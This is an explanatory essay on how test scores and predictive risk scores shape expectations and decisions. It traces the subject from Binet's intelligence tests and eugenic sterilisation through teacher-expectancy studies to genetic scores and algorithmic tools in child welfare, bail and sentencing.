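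Kathryn Asbury and Robert Plomin argued in *G is for Genes* (2014) that some children naturally find reading or mathematics difficult, and that genetic tests could help schools give them personalised support. If the support worked, a low score would lead to better results than it predicted. Much would depend on whether teachers responded to a low score by trying harder with the child or by expecting less.

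### Imagining a low score

In a 2021 study, Matthews and colleagues wrote that nobody had investigated the effects of genetic information in educational settings. They ran two online experiments with American adults aged 18 to 25. In the first, 477 people answered questions about themselves. Before answering, one group imagined being in college and having a DNA test that predicted fewer years of education than average. Another group imagined a high score, and a control group read nothing about genetics.

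People who imagined a low score rated themselves lower than the control group on confidence in their ability to do schoolwork (by 0.62 standard deviations), competence (0.59), self-esteem (0.35) and educational potential (0.34). A difference of 0.62 would put the average person in the low-score group below about 73% of the control group. Imagining a high score had no significant effect.

A fifth measure assessed "growth mindset", the belief that people can improve their intelligence, and the three groups gave almost the same answers. This fits poorly with the simplest account of genetic essentialism, in which a low score hurts people by convincing them that intelligence is fixed. The participants seem to have lowered their opinion of themselves without changing their view of intelligence in general. Their answers might have differed if they had been asked whether *educational potential* is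 fixed, since the test they imagined predicted years of schooling, not intelligence.

In the second experiment, 439 people rated an imaginary classmate called Jane. When Jane had a low score, they rated her ability to do well at school 0.40 standard deviations lower and her educational potential 0.38 lower. When she had a high score, they rated her competence 0.30 higher. Neither score affected their growth mindset or whether they thought of her as a failure. If teachers reacted in the same way, their expectations might affect a pupil who never saw the score.

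The main weakness of both experiments is that nobody received a score. Participants answered as if a test had given them a certain result, which invites them to give the reaction they think is normal. Over 40% of the people in the first experiment already had a degree, so they had to imagine a prediction that their education partly contradicted. Matthews and colleagues expect a real result to have a stronger effect. They may be right about people with little other evidence of their ability, but a student with years of good marks could dismiss a real score more easily than an instruction to imagine one.

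The experiments also cannot show whether genetic results discourage people more than other test results do, because no participants imagined failing an ordinary aptitude test. They measured what people said about their ability, not how well they performed, so any loss of confidence could be brief and have no effect on exam results.

### Scores before birth

Companies have also begun to sell polygenic scores for embryos, including scores for intelligence, to people having IVF. The parents can use the scores to decide which embryo to implant. A rough calculation shows how little difference this would make to a child's expected IQ. Suppose the parents have five embryos and choose the one with the highest score. The expected gain over choosing at random is about:

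gain = 1.16 × 15 × √(share of variation explained) / √2

Choosing the sibling with the highest genetic score out of five, rather than one at random, would gain about 2.5 IQ points on average if the score explains 4% of the variation in IQ, and about 4 points if it explains 10%. These estimates use the fact that the best of five random draws is, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and a standard deviation of IQ is 15 points. They also include a division by √2, because siblings differ less in their genetic scores than strangers do. Both estimates are optimistic because they treat the score as working equally well within and between families, when part of what it measures may be differences in upbringing that siblings don't have. By comparison, the IQs of ordinary siblings differ by about 12 points on average.

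The parents could expect much more than the actual gain. They know that they chose this child for intelligence, and may respond to early difficulties with extra lessons or disappointment. A child who learns about the score may wonder what it means to fall short of it. The experiments with imagined scores are too far from family life to show which of these possibilities is more likely.

To learn whether telling parents their child's intelligence score affects the child, researchers could study families who had chosen an embryo for medical reasons alone and randomly choose which parents to tell. Following children as they grew up would not be enough, because parents who pay for embryo scores probably have more money than other parents and care more about academic success. Their children might do well at school whatever their scores were.

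## Intelligence testing and the expectations it created

Schools, armies and courts acted on intelligence scores for most of a century before anyone tried to predict those scores from DNA. In 1904 the French government appointed a commission to decide how to teach children who were failing in ordinary classes. One of its members, the psychologist Alfred Binet, worked with the physician Théodore Simon on a reliable way to identify these children. Their 1905 scale, the first practical intelligence test, had thirty short tasks in order of difficulty, from following a lighted match with the eyes to explaining the difference between two abstract words. In 1908 they grouped the tasks by the age at which most children could do them, which gave each child a "mental age".

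Binet wanted to help children and also to protect them from their teachers' judgement. A school might call a pupil backward to get rid of a nuisance, and he thought a place in a special class would always count against a child. According to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Early and Modern Tests of Mental Abilities*, he did not believe the test measured inborn intelligence, and feared people would use it to label children and limit their opportunities. The Hechinger Report's *Even the father of IQ tests* adds that he didn't aim to rank children within a group. In 1909 he attacked the "brutal pessimism" of people who said nobody could raise a child's intelligence, and recommended exercises in attention and memory for pupils in special classes.

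### From a child's needs to a person's rank

American psychologists kept Binet's tasks but claimed much more for the results. Henry Goddard ran research at an institution in Vineland, New Jersey, for people then called "feeble-minded". *Intelligence Testing*, an online textbook chapter from Crump Lab, describes how he began using the test in 1908 and later published an English translation of Binet's papers. Goddard thought feeble-mindedness was a single inherited condition. In 1910 he coined the word "moron" for adults with a mental age of 8 to 12. They looked normal, and he believed only a trained tester could reliably detect them.

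In 1913 Goddard's assistants tested immigrants at Ellis Island, through interpreters, soon after a long sea voyage. About four in five scored as feeble-minded. The assistants had passed over people who seemed obviously normal, so the figure could not describe immigrants in general. Goddard thought that deprivation might explain many of the low scores. By 1928 he had also changed his mind about "morons", and said that most of them could be educated and did not need to live in institutions.

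Lewis Terman of Stanford University went further than Goddard in applying the test to ordinary children. In *The Binet-Simon Scale for Measuring Intelligence* (Terman, 1911), he gave his first impressions from trying it on about 400 of them. His revision of 1916, the Stanford-Binet, popularised the intelligence quotient, or IQ:

IQ = 100 × mental age / actual age

A 10-year-old with a mental age of 8 has an IQ of 80. Mental age rises as a child grows, but the ratio of mental age to actual age tends to stay roughly the same, so an IQ is easier than a mental age to mistake for a fixed property of the person. Terman believed intelligence was mostly inherited. He predicted that testing would bring tens of thousands of "high-grade defectives" under society's surveillance.

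The US Army was the first to use intelligence tests on a mass scale. In 1917 and 1918, psychologists under Robert Yerkes tested about 1.7 million men, using a written test called Alpha for those who could read English and a picture test called Beta for those who couldn't. They graded each man from A to E and advised the army on whom to train as officers and whom to discharge. In one Alpha question, men had to say whether Crisco was a medicine, a disinfectant, a toothpaste or a food, and in one Beta item they had to notice that a drawing of a tennis court had no net.

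Yerkes and his colleagues claimed to have measured native intelligence. They put the average white recruit's mental age at about 13, a year above Goddard's upper limit for a "moron". The journalist Walter Lippmann replied in 1922 that the average adult could not have less than average adult intelligence, so the scale must be wrong. Immigrant recruits scored higher the longer they had lived in America. An obvious explanation is that they had learned English and become used to American life, but the psychologist Carl Brigham argued in 1923 that each wave of immigrants had been less intelligent than the one before. In 1930 he withdrew his conclusions about national and racial differences.

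Officers made limited use of the grades, and the army soon dropped the programme. State institutions, however, could use a test result to justify sterilisation, which was irreversible. Virginia's evidence for sterilising Carrie Buck, in the case that reached the Supreme Court in 1927, included Stanford-Binet results that gave her a mental age of 9 and her mother one of just under 8. Officials claimed that the defect was hereditary, and to support this they needed evidence from a third generation. Carrie's daughter was about seven months old and too young for the test, so they relied on a social worker's impression that the baby was "not quite normal".

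Carrie's teachers had promoted her normally until her foster parents took her out of school. Her daughter made the honour roll before dying of an illness at eight. The case for sterilising Carrie depended on a prediction about her future children, which could never be checked because the operation prevented her from having any more. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under laws of this kind.

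### Sorting pupils

Psychologists who had worked on the army tests soon adapted them for schools. The National Intelligence Tests of 1920 let a teacher test a whole class at once with pencil and paper. In 1922 Terman proposed that schools divide pupils into five tracks, from "gifted" to "special", and many American districts adopted some form of ability grouping. Pupils in a slow track got easier work, so they had less chance to learn the material on the next test.

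England and Wales sorted children more sharply. Under the Education Act of 1944, most local authorities gave children an exam called the eleven-plus at about age eleven. It usually covered English, arithmetic and reasoning. Supporters such as the psychologist Cyril Burt claimed that tests at that age could measure inborn general ability. Roughly a fifth to a quarter of children won places at academic grammar schools, and most of the rest went to secondary modern schools, which offered a more practical education.

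The eleven-plus cut-off depended on how many grammar school places an area had, so a child who passed in one county would have failed in another. In 1957 researchers at the National Foundation for Educational Research estimated that even good selection methods sent about one child in ten to the wrong kind of school. Most secondary modern pupils left at 15, before the national exams that grammar school pupils took at 16. As more secondary moderns began to offer the exams in the 1950s, many pupils who had failed the eleven-plus passed them.

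In California, schools could place a child with a low IQ score in a class for the "educable mentally retarded". These classes taught basic practical skills and did not prepare children to return to ordinary lessons. In the 1970s, Black children made up about 10% of the state's pupils but 25% of the pupils in these classes. Several Black families from San Francisco sued in *Larry P. v. Riles*. Black psychologists retested the families' children, using more familiar wording and giving them more encouragement, and all scored above the cut-off of 75.

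The retests show that a child's label could depend on who gave the test, but they do not show which scores were right, because the psychologists had deliberately changed the conditions. In 1979 Judge Robert Peckham banned California from using IQ tests to place Black children in these classes, which he called "dead-end". The following year a judge in Chicago went through similar tests question by question, found only a few questions that seemed biased, and allowed the tests. Removing biased questions would not have met Peckham's objection to the classes. Binet had also wanted tests to select children for special classes, but he meant the classes to help them catch up.

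### The children who were supposed to bloom

This history cannot show how much the expectations mattered, because pupils with low scores often did have trouble learning. Robert Rosenthal, a Harvard psychologist, and Lenore Jacobson, a school principal, isolated the effect of expectations by inventing them. *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968) describes how they told teachers at an elementary school in South San Francisco that a new Harvard test had identified children about to show a spurt in intellectual growth. The test was really a little-known IQ test, and the researchers had chosen the "spurters", later often called "bloomers", at random.

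About a fifth of the pupils got the false label. These were the average gains in IQ over the following year:

| Grade | Labelled children | Gain | Other children | Gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 27.4 | 48 | 12.0 | +15.4 |
| 2 | 12 | 16.5 | 47 | 7.0 | +9.5 |
| 3 | 14 | 5.0 | 40 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 5.6 | 49 | 2.2 | +3.4 |
| 5 | 9 | 17.4 | 26 | 17.5 | about 0 |
| 6 | 11 | 10.0 | 45 | 10.7 | −0.7 |
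| All | 65 | 12.2 | 255 | 8.4 | +3.8 |

The overall difference is statistically significant, but it comes mostly from 19 children in the first two grades. Of those 19, 47% gained at least 20 points, compared with 19% of their classmates. A follow-up in two Midwestern schools, which Rosenthal and Jacobson report in a footnote, found no effect on total IQ. On the reasoning part of the test, labelled boys gained more than other boys and labelled girls gained less than other girls, the reverse of the pattern in California.

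Critics concentrated on the test. The psychologist Richard Snow pointed out in his review, *Unfinished Pygmalion* (Snow, 1969), that the test had no norms for scores below 60, yet the average reasoning IQ was 58 for children about to enter first grade and 31 for the unlabelled children in the lowest group. One child's reasoning score went from 17 to 148, then to 110 and 112. Robert Thorndike, an expert on testing, made the same complaint: "When the clock strikes 14, it is time to throw away the clock!" (quoted in the Shanker Institute's *False Research vs. Public Schools*, 1971, a reprinted column).

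The test was equally bad for all the children, so its flaws alone would not favour the labelled ones. But they made large differences more likely to arise by chance, especially among seven children in one grade and twelve in another. Jussim (2007), in *Teacher Expectations*, notes that five labelled children had enormous gains, such as from 111 to 208, and that the difference between the groups vanishes without them. This check is one-sided, because leaving out only labelled children with large gains would shrink almost any difference, but a result that depends on five such scores is still weak evidence.

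The teachers also gave the tests themselves, so they could have encouraged or coached the children they expected to do well. But they said afterwards that they had hardly glanced at the lists and could not remember the names. Snow thought Rosenthal and Jacobson had not addressed this, since it is hard to see how names the teachers had forgotten could change a year of teaching. A teacher could keep an early impression of a child after forgetting where it came from, but the experiment offers no evidence that this happened.

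The researchers labelled children only as promising, because telling teachers that randomly chosen children were slow would have been unethical. Even a flawless version of the experiment would therefore not show how much a low score harms a child.

### When teachers believe a false score

Other researchers repeated the experiment with mixed results. Stephen Raudenbush suspected that many of them had failed to change what the teachers expected, because the teachers already knew the children. In one experiment, 61% of teachers said afterwards that the false test results had not led them to expect any improvement. Raudenbush (1984), in *Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ*, combined 18 experiments. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, or less than 2 IQ points, but it depended heavily on when the teachers got the false information:

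| How long teachers had known the pupils | Experiments | Average effect (standard deviations) | Approximate IQ points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 4 | 0.32 | 4.8 |
| One week | 3 | 0.26 | 3.9 |
| Two weeks | 3 | 0.08 | 1.2 |
| More than two weeks | 8 | −0.04 | −0.6 |

If a school set the cut-off for an academic track at the middle score, an effect of 0.32 would mean that about 58% of the labelled children qualified, compared with 42% of the others. Raudenbush acknowledges that researchers who reached teachers early also tended to try harder to deceive them, for instance by falsifying past grades as well as IQ scores, so timing may not explain the whole pattern. Larger experiments also tended to find smaller effects.

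Coaching by testers doesn't seem to explain the whole effect. When teachers had known the pupils for two weeks or less, the effect was 0.34 if the testers knew which children had the label and 0.21 if they didn't. But in the one experiment that varied whether testers knew, the effect fell from 0.85 to 0.19 when they didn't. Some of the apparent intellectual growth in these studies may therefore have come from how adults gave the test.

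Raudenbush also found effects in the first two grades and in seventh grade, but almost none in between. This counts against the idea that young children are just more impressionable. Many seventh-graders had just moved to a new school where nobody knew them, while teachers in the middle grades had probably heard about their pupils from colleagues. A false score seems to matter most when a teacher knows little else about a pupil. Teachers can be in the same position when a school sends them a computer's predictions, such as dropout scores, before term starts.

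### Mostly accurate expectations

Outside experiments, teachers usually base their expectations on past grades and how the child works rather than on made-up scores, and this information is usually good. In *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies* (2005), Lee Jussim and Kent Harber reviewed 35 years of research and concluded that self-fulfilling prophecies occur in classrooms but are usually small. They also concluded that teachers' expectations may predict pupils' results more because they are accurate than because they affect those results.

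Jussim's 2007 summary describes how researchers separate accuracy from influence. They record a teacher's expectations early in the year, test pupils at the end, and adjust for earlier achievement, family background and sometimes motivation. The expectations usually still predict the results, with a standardised effect of about 0.1 to 0.2. This means that when a teacher's expectation for a pupil is one standard deviation higher, the pupil's test score tends to be 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations higher. Jussim estimates that accuracy accounts for two-thirds to three-quarters of the link between expectations and later achievement, and self-fulfilling prophecy for the rest.

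Teachers' expectations predict grades more strongly than they predict standardised test scores, probably because teachers award the grades. A teacher who thinks highly of a pupil may give the same essay a higher mark. The pupil's record then improves without the pupil having learned any more, much as extra police patrols can raise recorded crime without any change in actual crime.

An expectation is "accurate" here if it fits what the pupil has achieved so far, whatever the cause. Suppose a first-grade teacher wrongly expects little of a child and gives her easier books, so she doesn't learn to read as well as she would have. Her second-grade teacher can see that she reads badly and expect little of her, and a study that adjusts for past achievement will count that low expectation as accurate. Jussim and Harber's conclusion holds for the effect of one teacher in one year. Whether the child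 has also suffered from earlier teachers' expectations depends on how long such effects last.

The effects on some children may also be larger than the averages. According to Jussim, some of the strongest effects ever measured were among Black pupils, poor pupils and pupils with a history of low achievement. He describes diagnostic labels such as "learning disabled" as powerful sources of expectations, presumably because they seem scientific, and says that large minorities of pupils have the wrong label. But he also writes that the best evidence suggests high expectations help pupils more than low ones harm them, contrary to the common assumption.

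### Do small effects add up?

Suppose that every year a boy's teacher expects too little of him, and this lowers his achievement by 0.1 standard deviations. If none of the loss faded, he would be 0.6 standard deviations behind after six years. If half of his accumulated loss faded each year, it would level off at just under 0.2 and would shrink once a teacher expected more of him. Whether teachers' mistakes add up to a lasting difference therefore depends at least as much on how quickly the losses fade as on the size of each year's effect.

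The best evidence on this comes from North Carolina, where teachers rated every pupil's mastery of mathematics and reading on a four-level scale before seeing state test results. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom*, Hill and Jones (2021) used ratings from other years to identify generally optimistic teachers. They then compared the same pupil's results under more and less optimistic teachers. An expectation one level higher raised a pupil's test score by about 0.07 standard deviations. Teachers did not mark these multiple-choice tests, so generous marking cannot explain the gain.

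Hill and Jones checked whether a pupil's *future* teacher also appeared to affect the current score, which would have suggested a flaw in the method, and found no such effect. Optimistic teachers may also teach better in other ways, which this check does not rule out. The study also measured teachers' general optimism rather than the effect of giving one pupil a false label.

The gains did not last into later years unless pupils kept the same teacher, in which case the first year's expectation had an even larger effect on the second year's test. This fits the view that the teacher's behaviour sustains the effect. Jussim and Harber also thought self-fulfilling prophecies were more likely to fade than to accumulate.

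An expectation could have a lasting effect if someone uses it to make a decision that is hard to reverse. Hill and Jones cite a study of American high-school pupils by Papageorge, Gershenson and Kang, who used disagreements between two teachers about the same pupil. Pupils whose teachers expected them to finish college were more likely to do so. Hill and Jones also cite a Dutch experiment in which teachers marked identical essays. The teachers had lower expectations of the type of school the writer could attend when the name suggested an ethnic minority. If such an expectation influenced which school a child went to, better teaching the next year might not undo the effect.

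### Cashiers and their managers

Expectations also affect adults at work. *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Glover, Pallais and Pariente, 2017) studied 204 new cashiers in 34 branches of a French supermarket chain. A computer set their schedules, so they could not choose their managers, and most worked under several. About 28% had names suggesting North African or sub-Saharan African origin.

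Glover and colleagues measured managers' bias with an implicit association test, which times how quickly people sort words. Managers got a higher bias score if they sorted faster when North African names shared a side of the screen with words such as "incompetent". The researchers then compared each cashier's performance under more and less biased managers. They used the other cashiers as a check, in case the biased managers were worse at their jobs.

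When a manager's bias was one standard deviation higher, minority cashiers' absence rate rose by about 1 percentage point, a large increase compared with the average rate of 1.6%. They scanned 0.28 fewer items a minute, compared with an average of 18.5, and took 1.2 seconds longer between customers. They also stayed about 3 minutes less on the days they came in. Other cashiers showed no such decline. Because the store paid by the hour, managers' bias also lowered minority cashiers' pay, by 2.5% according to Glover and colleagues' estimate.

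Hostility does not seem to have been the cause. In a later survey, minority cashiers did not report that biased managers disliked them or gave them worse tasks, and they said these managers assigned them less cleaning. But they were less likely to remember these managers. Since all cashiers worked better under managers they remembered, Glover and colleagues suggest that biased managers interacted less with minority staff, who then put in less effort. The researchers reached only about half of the cashiers they tried to survey, and whether a cashier remembers a manager is a rough measure of how much they interacted.

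Across all their shifts, minority and majority cashiers performed about equally well. An auditor who looked only at those averages would see no sign of a problem. Under unbiased managers, however, minority cashiers served an estimated 9% more customers than majority cashiers. This could mean that the company had hired minority workers only if they were better than other applicants, and that biased managers then lowered their performance enough to make the averages about equal.

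The study is stronger evidence than most because it measured real work over 4,371 shifts and the cashiers didn't know about the research. Its weakest part is the measure of bias. People often get quite different results when they retake the test, and the managers took it on average 17 months after the shifts. Glover and colleagues think it very unlikely that these particular cashiers shaped the managers' scores, but they cannot rule out that earlier experiences with minority staff did. An association between names and words also doesn't show what a manager would have predicted about any one cashier.

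### What a place at a better school did

A school can change a pupil's life through placement even if nobody's expectations have any effect. *Girls Benefit Most from Attending an Elite School*, a summary by the research institute IZA, describes how children in Aberdeen in the 1960s were assigned to elite or non-elite secondary schools by a strict test-score threshold. Researchers can estimate the effect of attending an elite school by comparing pupils who scored just above the threshold with those who scored just below it.

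Clark and Del Bono (2016), in *The Long-Run Effects of Attending an Elite School*, found that attending an elite school greatly affected how much education people completed. Two children who were almost equally able at the end of primary school could therefore end up with quite different qualifications. Those qualifications alone might look like proof that the test had correctly identified the academic children.

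The effects on working life were much smaller. Women who had gone to the elite schools earned more, but Clark and Del Bono found no significant effect on most other labour market outcomes. In their 2014 working paper, they suggest that men who missed the elite schools may have done well because they had good vocational training options, and that men elsewhere might have had fewer. If so, the harm from failing a test depends partly on what a society offers to people who fail.

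These results combine the effects of everything that came with the place, including the teaching, other pupils, curriculum and label. They can't show whether a pupil who failed lost confidence or had fewer advanced courses to take. They also cover only children who scored near the pass mark. According to IZA's summary, other research on elite schools has mostly found marginal effects at best on test scores and college outcomes, so Aberdeen may be unusual.

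### The case for testing everyone

Intelligence tests predict how well people do at school and work. Jussim describes scores as often the best predictors of many important outcomes in life. In 2007 Ian Deary and colleagues reported that general ability at 11 correlated at 0.81 with results in national exams at 16 among more than 70,000 English children. The correlation with job performance is weaker. A 2022 review by Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated it at 0.31, down from the previous standard estimate of 0.51.

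The scores themselves could have contributed to such correlations, since English schools saw their pupils' results and could use them to group pupils. But expectancy effects of 0.1 or 0.2 are far too small to produce a correlation of 0.81. Most of what the tests predict must come from differences that already existed when the children took them, whether from genes, families or earlier schooling. A school that stopped testing would still have pupils who needed very different teaching.

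It would also have to identify them in some other way, usually by relying on the judgement of adults. NBER's *Who Gets into Gifted and Talented Education Programs?* (2015) describes one of the largest school districts in the United States, which until 2005 considered pupils' IQ for its gifted classes only after parents and teachers had recommended them. The district then began screening every pupil with a short test and gave a full IQ test to those who did well. It left the standard for admission unchanged.

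*Can Universal Screening Increase the Representation of Low Income and Minority Students* (Card and Giuliano, 2015) found that screening all pupils greatly increased the number of poor and minority pupils in gifted classes, with 80% more Black pupils and 130% more Hispanic pupils. Parents and teachers had been systematically overlooking these pupils, along with girls and children still learning English. The newly identified children benefited from the classes at least as much as those whom parents and teachers would have recommended anyway.

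This is strong evidence against leaving selection to teachers, but it doesn't show that an IQ cut-off alone would have been enough. The district already accepted poor pupils and English learners at a lower IQ than other pupils. The old system also used IQ tests, but under the new one a child could take the test without an adult first expecting them to do well. An article in the education magazine Kappan similarly argues that standardised tests select pupils for advanced work better than subjective judgement does, provided that schools test everyone.

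The district later suspended universal screening to save money, and the gaps between groups returned to about their earlier size.

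## How institutions adopt scores and act on them

Before a score can affect anyone, an institution buys or builds a model, sets the cut-offs, chooses what staff will see, and may attach a default action to each label. Staff then decide what to do and write down their reasons. The score stays on file, where someone may later use it for another purpose. Each of these steps can hide some of the score's uncertainty, and people who can't see the uncertainty have less reason to check whether the label is wrong.

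### Buying a prediction

Agencies often adopt scores because they have more cases than they can investigate. In the United States, people report more than seven million children a year to child protection agencies, which have to decide which reports to investigate. *Better Together?* (2025) found that most children in California whom officials confirmed as victims for the first time had an earlier report that nobody investigated. The director of human services in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, told the news site StateScoop that the county's scoring tool had saved time and reduced racial disparities. In March 2026 the federal government published a brief on the opportunities such tools offer, and the think tank FREOPP welcomed it.

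Agencies may adopt a tool long before there is evidence that it works. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) reports that by 2015 about half of American public schools had a system for predicting dropout. In a randomised trial of such systems in 73 schools, absenteeism fell slightly after a year, but suspensions and low grades did not change.

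The buyer also accepts a choice of what to predict, and the outcome in the records may not be the one that staff care about. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied a tool in Douglas County, Colorado, that estimates the chance that officials will remove a child from home within two years. That isn't the same as the chance that someone is hurting the child. If officials removed children from some families too readily in the past, similar families will get higher scores.

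### From points to a colour

In Kentucky's bail system, a single point could change a defendant's risk label. From 2011 to 2013, the state scored defendants on twelve questions, which *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces. A total of 0 to 5 points was "low risk", 6 to 13 "moderate" and 14 to 24 "high". Suppose a man already has a case pending (7 points), has missed a court date (2), and has a conviction for a minor offence (2) and a history of drug abuse (2). His 13 points make him a moderate risk. If nobody has verified that he has enough money to live on, he gets another point and becomes a high risk.

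The form counts an unchecked fact the same as a bad one. One call to the man's employer might correct the label, but the judge wouldn't know to ask for it, because Kentucky's judges saw only the label, not the points.

Twice a year, Wisconsin sent its schools a list of pupils with a green, yellow or red mark beside each name to show the risk of not graduating on time, according to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin's racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023). About 97% of the pupils marked green (low risk) graduated on time, as did 70% of those marked red (high risk), so a teacher who took red to mean "will drop out" would have been wrong about most of them.

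In Douglas County, staff saw a score from 1 to 20 on a dial, beside a chart of how often officials removed children with each score from their homes. Children who scored below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, and children who scored 20 had a 35% chance, so about two-thirds of children with the highest score would stay at home. Yet in the meetings that Eiermann and colleagues studied, caseworkers discussed the score but never the percentages.

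In laboratory experiments, people respond to a display of a model's confidence, but it doesn't always help them. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020) had people guess whether strangers earned more than $50,000 a year, with advice from a model. Participants sensibly followed the advice more often when the model's confidence was high, but seeing the confidence didn't make their final answers more accurate. The cases where the model's confidence was low were mostly difficult for people too, so they had little to add.

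The displayed confidence may also be wrong. Jingshu Li and colleagues found in 2024 that people relied too much on an overconfident AI and too little on an underconfident one. Helping people notice that the AI's confidence was wrong reduced their overreliance but made them distrust good advice. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), Li and colleagues found that people's confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's, and the effect continued after the AI was gone. It was weaker when people learned immediately whether each answer was right. Caseworkers and judges seldom get such feedback, and their decisions have much higher stakes than those in the experiments.

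### What caseworkers do with a score

Critics of scoring often say that officials defer to machines. Eiermann and colleagues could test this claim directly because Douglas County recorded its caseworkers' meetings. Their transcripts cover 207 reports of possible abuse or neglect. For each report, a team read the family's history and the new allegations, discussed them, and reached a first view. The county had randomly given some teams access to the score, and those teams then looked it up before making a final decision.

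The teams paid most attention to very high and very low scores. They had to choose between investigating and closing the case, and a score near the middle didn't help them decide. "That's a very neutral number for me," one caseworker said of a 12. When a score matched the team's view, nobody questioned it and the team moved on.

When a score differed from their own judgment, the caseworkers usually explained it away. Some of their explanations were good. The model used past records and not the new report, so it couldn't account for a recent injury or divorce. In one case a team closed a report despite a score of 19, because officials had already investigated the old problems that seemed to explain it. Others were guesses. For example, caseworkers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, but the model didn't use them.

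Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. The scores were 16 and 20, and both times the team took further action on a report it had meant to close. Overall, reports with higher scores were not investigated more often, although a sample this small could miss a moderate relationship.

This is good evidence that officials do not automatically defer to scores, but the procedure made deference unlikely. The caseworkers formed a view before they saw the score, worked in a group, and had learned in training that they did not have to follow it. They also knew that researchers were recording them, and the tool was new. An official who sees the score first, alone and in a hurry, might behave differently.

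Scores had more influence in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, ran a randomised trial with 4,752 referrals in which supervisors saw the score alongside the usual case records. When they saw it, they placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, with little change for other children. The trial found fewer later reports of maltreatment and no sign of wider racial disparities. As in Douglas County, officials responded mainly to extreme scores, but here the response was large enough to change what happened to children.

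Workers' experience may also affect how closely they follow scores. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of a child abuse hotline, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of colleagues who had made such decisions before the tool was introduced. The newer workers may have deferred more to the scores, or they may have learned to give facts the same weight as the model does. If they did defer, an office with high staff turnover could rely on its tool more each year without anyone deciding to.

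An agency can also push staff towards the score by making it the default. In Allegheny County, the highest scores trigger a recommendation to investigate. A software fault there gave some families the wrong score. The hotline workers didn't know about the fault, but they followed wrong scores less often than correct ones. They could do this because they had other information about each family and the authority to disagree.

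Staff without clear authority to disagree with a score may manipulate the assessment instead. UConn Today's *Too Hot or Too Cold?* describes research on a risk assessment that came with no guidance on how to combine the score with professional judgement. Some workers manipulated the assessment. In other cases, workers escalated families they probably would not have considered at risk themselves. Manipulation can correct a wrong label for one family, but it leaves a false record that the assessment and the worker agreed.

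These differences between offices make it hard to generalize about what scores do. *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) examined more than a million investigations in 121 counties. After agencies adopted risk models, they confirmed fewer cases of maltreatment among Black and Hispanic children but more among poor children and those at high risk.

### Judges and the fear of blame

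Judges will hear about it if a defendant they release commits a violent crime the next week, but they will never find out which of the defendants they kept in jail would have stayed out of trouble. This gives them a reason to be harsh, and a reason to welcome a score they can partly blame if someone they release commits a crime.

Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, tested whether adding recommendations to risk labels changed judges' decisions in Kentucky. Judges there already received the labels when, in June 2011, a new law recommended that they release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money for bail. The law made no recommendation about high-risk defendants. The predictions stayed the same, so if judges used the system only for information, their bail decisions should not have changed.

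Before the law, about 90% of defendants were low or moderate risk, but judges released only 32% of them without money bail. The recommendation raised that share by 10 to 15 percentage points. Albright also compared defendants just below and just above the cut-off between 13 and 14 points, before and after the law. Lenient decisions rose by about 50% among those just below the cut-off.

Albright's explanation is that judges could now blame the legislature if a release went badly. That fits the results, but some judges may simply have done what lawmakers asked. Either way, the machine gave them no new information, so they weren't deferring to its superior knowledge.

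The recommendation also helped white defendants more than Black defendants with the same score. Most of this gap arose because judges in areas with more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation. A uniform rule can therefore widen a racial gap even if every judge treats Black and white defendants in their own court alike.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) examines the risk scores that Virginia judges used at sentencing. The state wanted to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison and jail. Offenders who scored just inside the low-risk cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those just outside it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The label influenced judges, but they still locked up more than half of the offenders whom the system recommended for an alternative.

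Judges were especially likely to overrule the score for young people. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so young defendants got high scores, but courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy. Use of the scores raised young defendants' chance of being locked up by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the increase would have been 15 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations. The scores changed who was punished without reducing the number locked up, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

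Virginia's scores for sex offenders allowed judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores but did not call for shorter sentences for people with low ones. Offenders just above the cut-off got sentences about 34% longer than those just below it, yet sentences for sex offenders as a whole fell, which nobody had intended. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges who wanted to be lenient, which is close to Albright's explanation.

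Fear of blame also affects what officials write down. One Douglas County team worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision to close a case "because of the score". An official can cite a high score in the file as the reason for following it, but needs a stronger reason to ignore it. The file may then contain the label without the number, as in the Dutch court judgments that gave an offender's OxRec category but seldom the percentage. An official who reads such a file years later can't tell whether the person scored just above the cutoff for that category.

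### What a security level does to a prisoner

California uses a score to place most prisoners in one of four security levels. When the state tested a new scoring system, it randomly assigned prisoners to the old system or the new one. As a result, some prisoners who qualified for level III went to level III prisons, while others like them went to much less restrictive level I prisons.

In *Unintended Consequences*, Gaes and Camp (2009) followed these prisoners after their release. Those held in level III returned to prison at a rate 31% higher than those held in level I. Both groups had the same classification, so the difference came from where the state had put them.

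The experiment can't separate the effects of harsher conditions from those of the other prisoners or of how parole officers treat someone who has been in a tougher prison. It was also small, covering 561 prisoners and a single comparison between high and low security (Caceres Bravo, 2024, *The Effects of Prisons on Inmate Misconduct and Later Outcomes*). Chen and Shapiro (2006) found something similar in federal prisons, where prisoners just over a security cut-off were rearrested at about twice the rate of those just under it, but their samples were small too.

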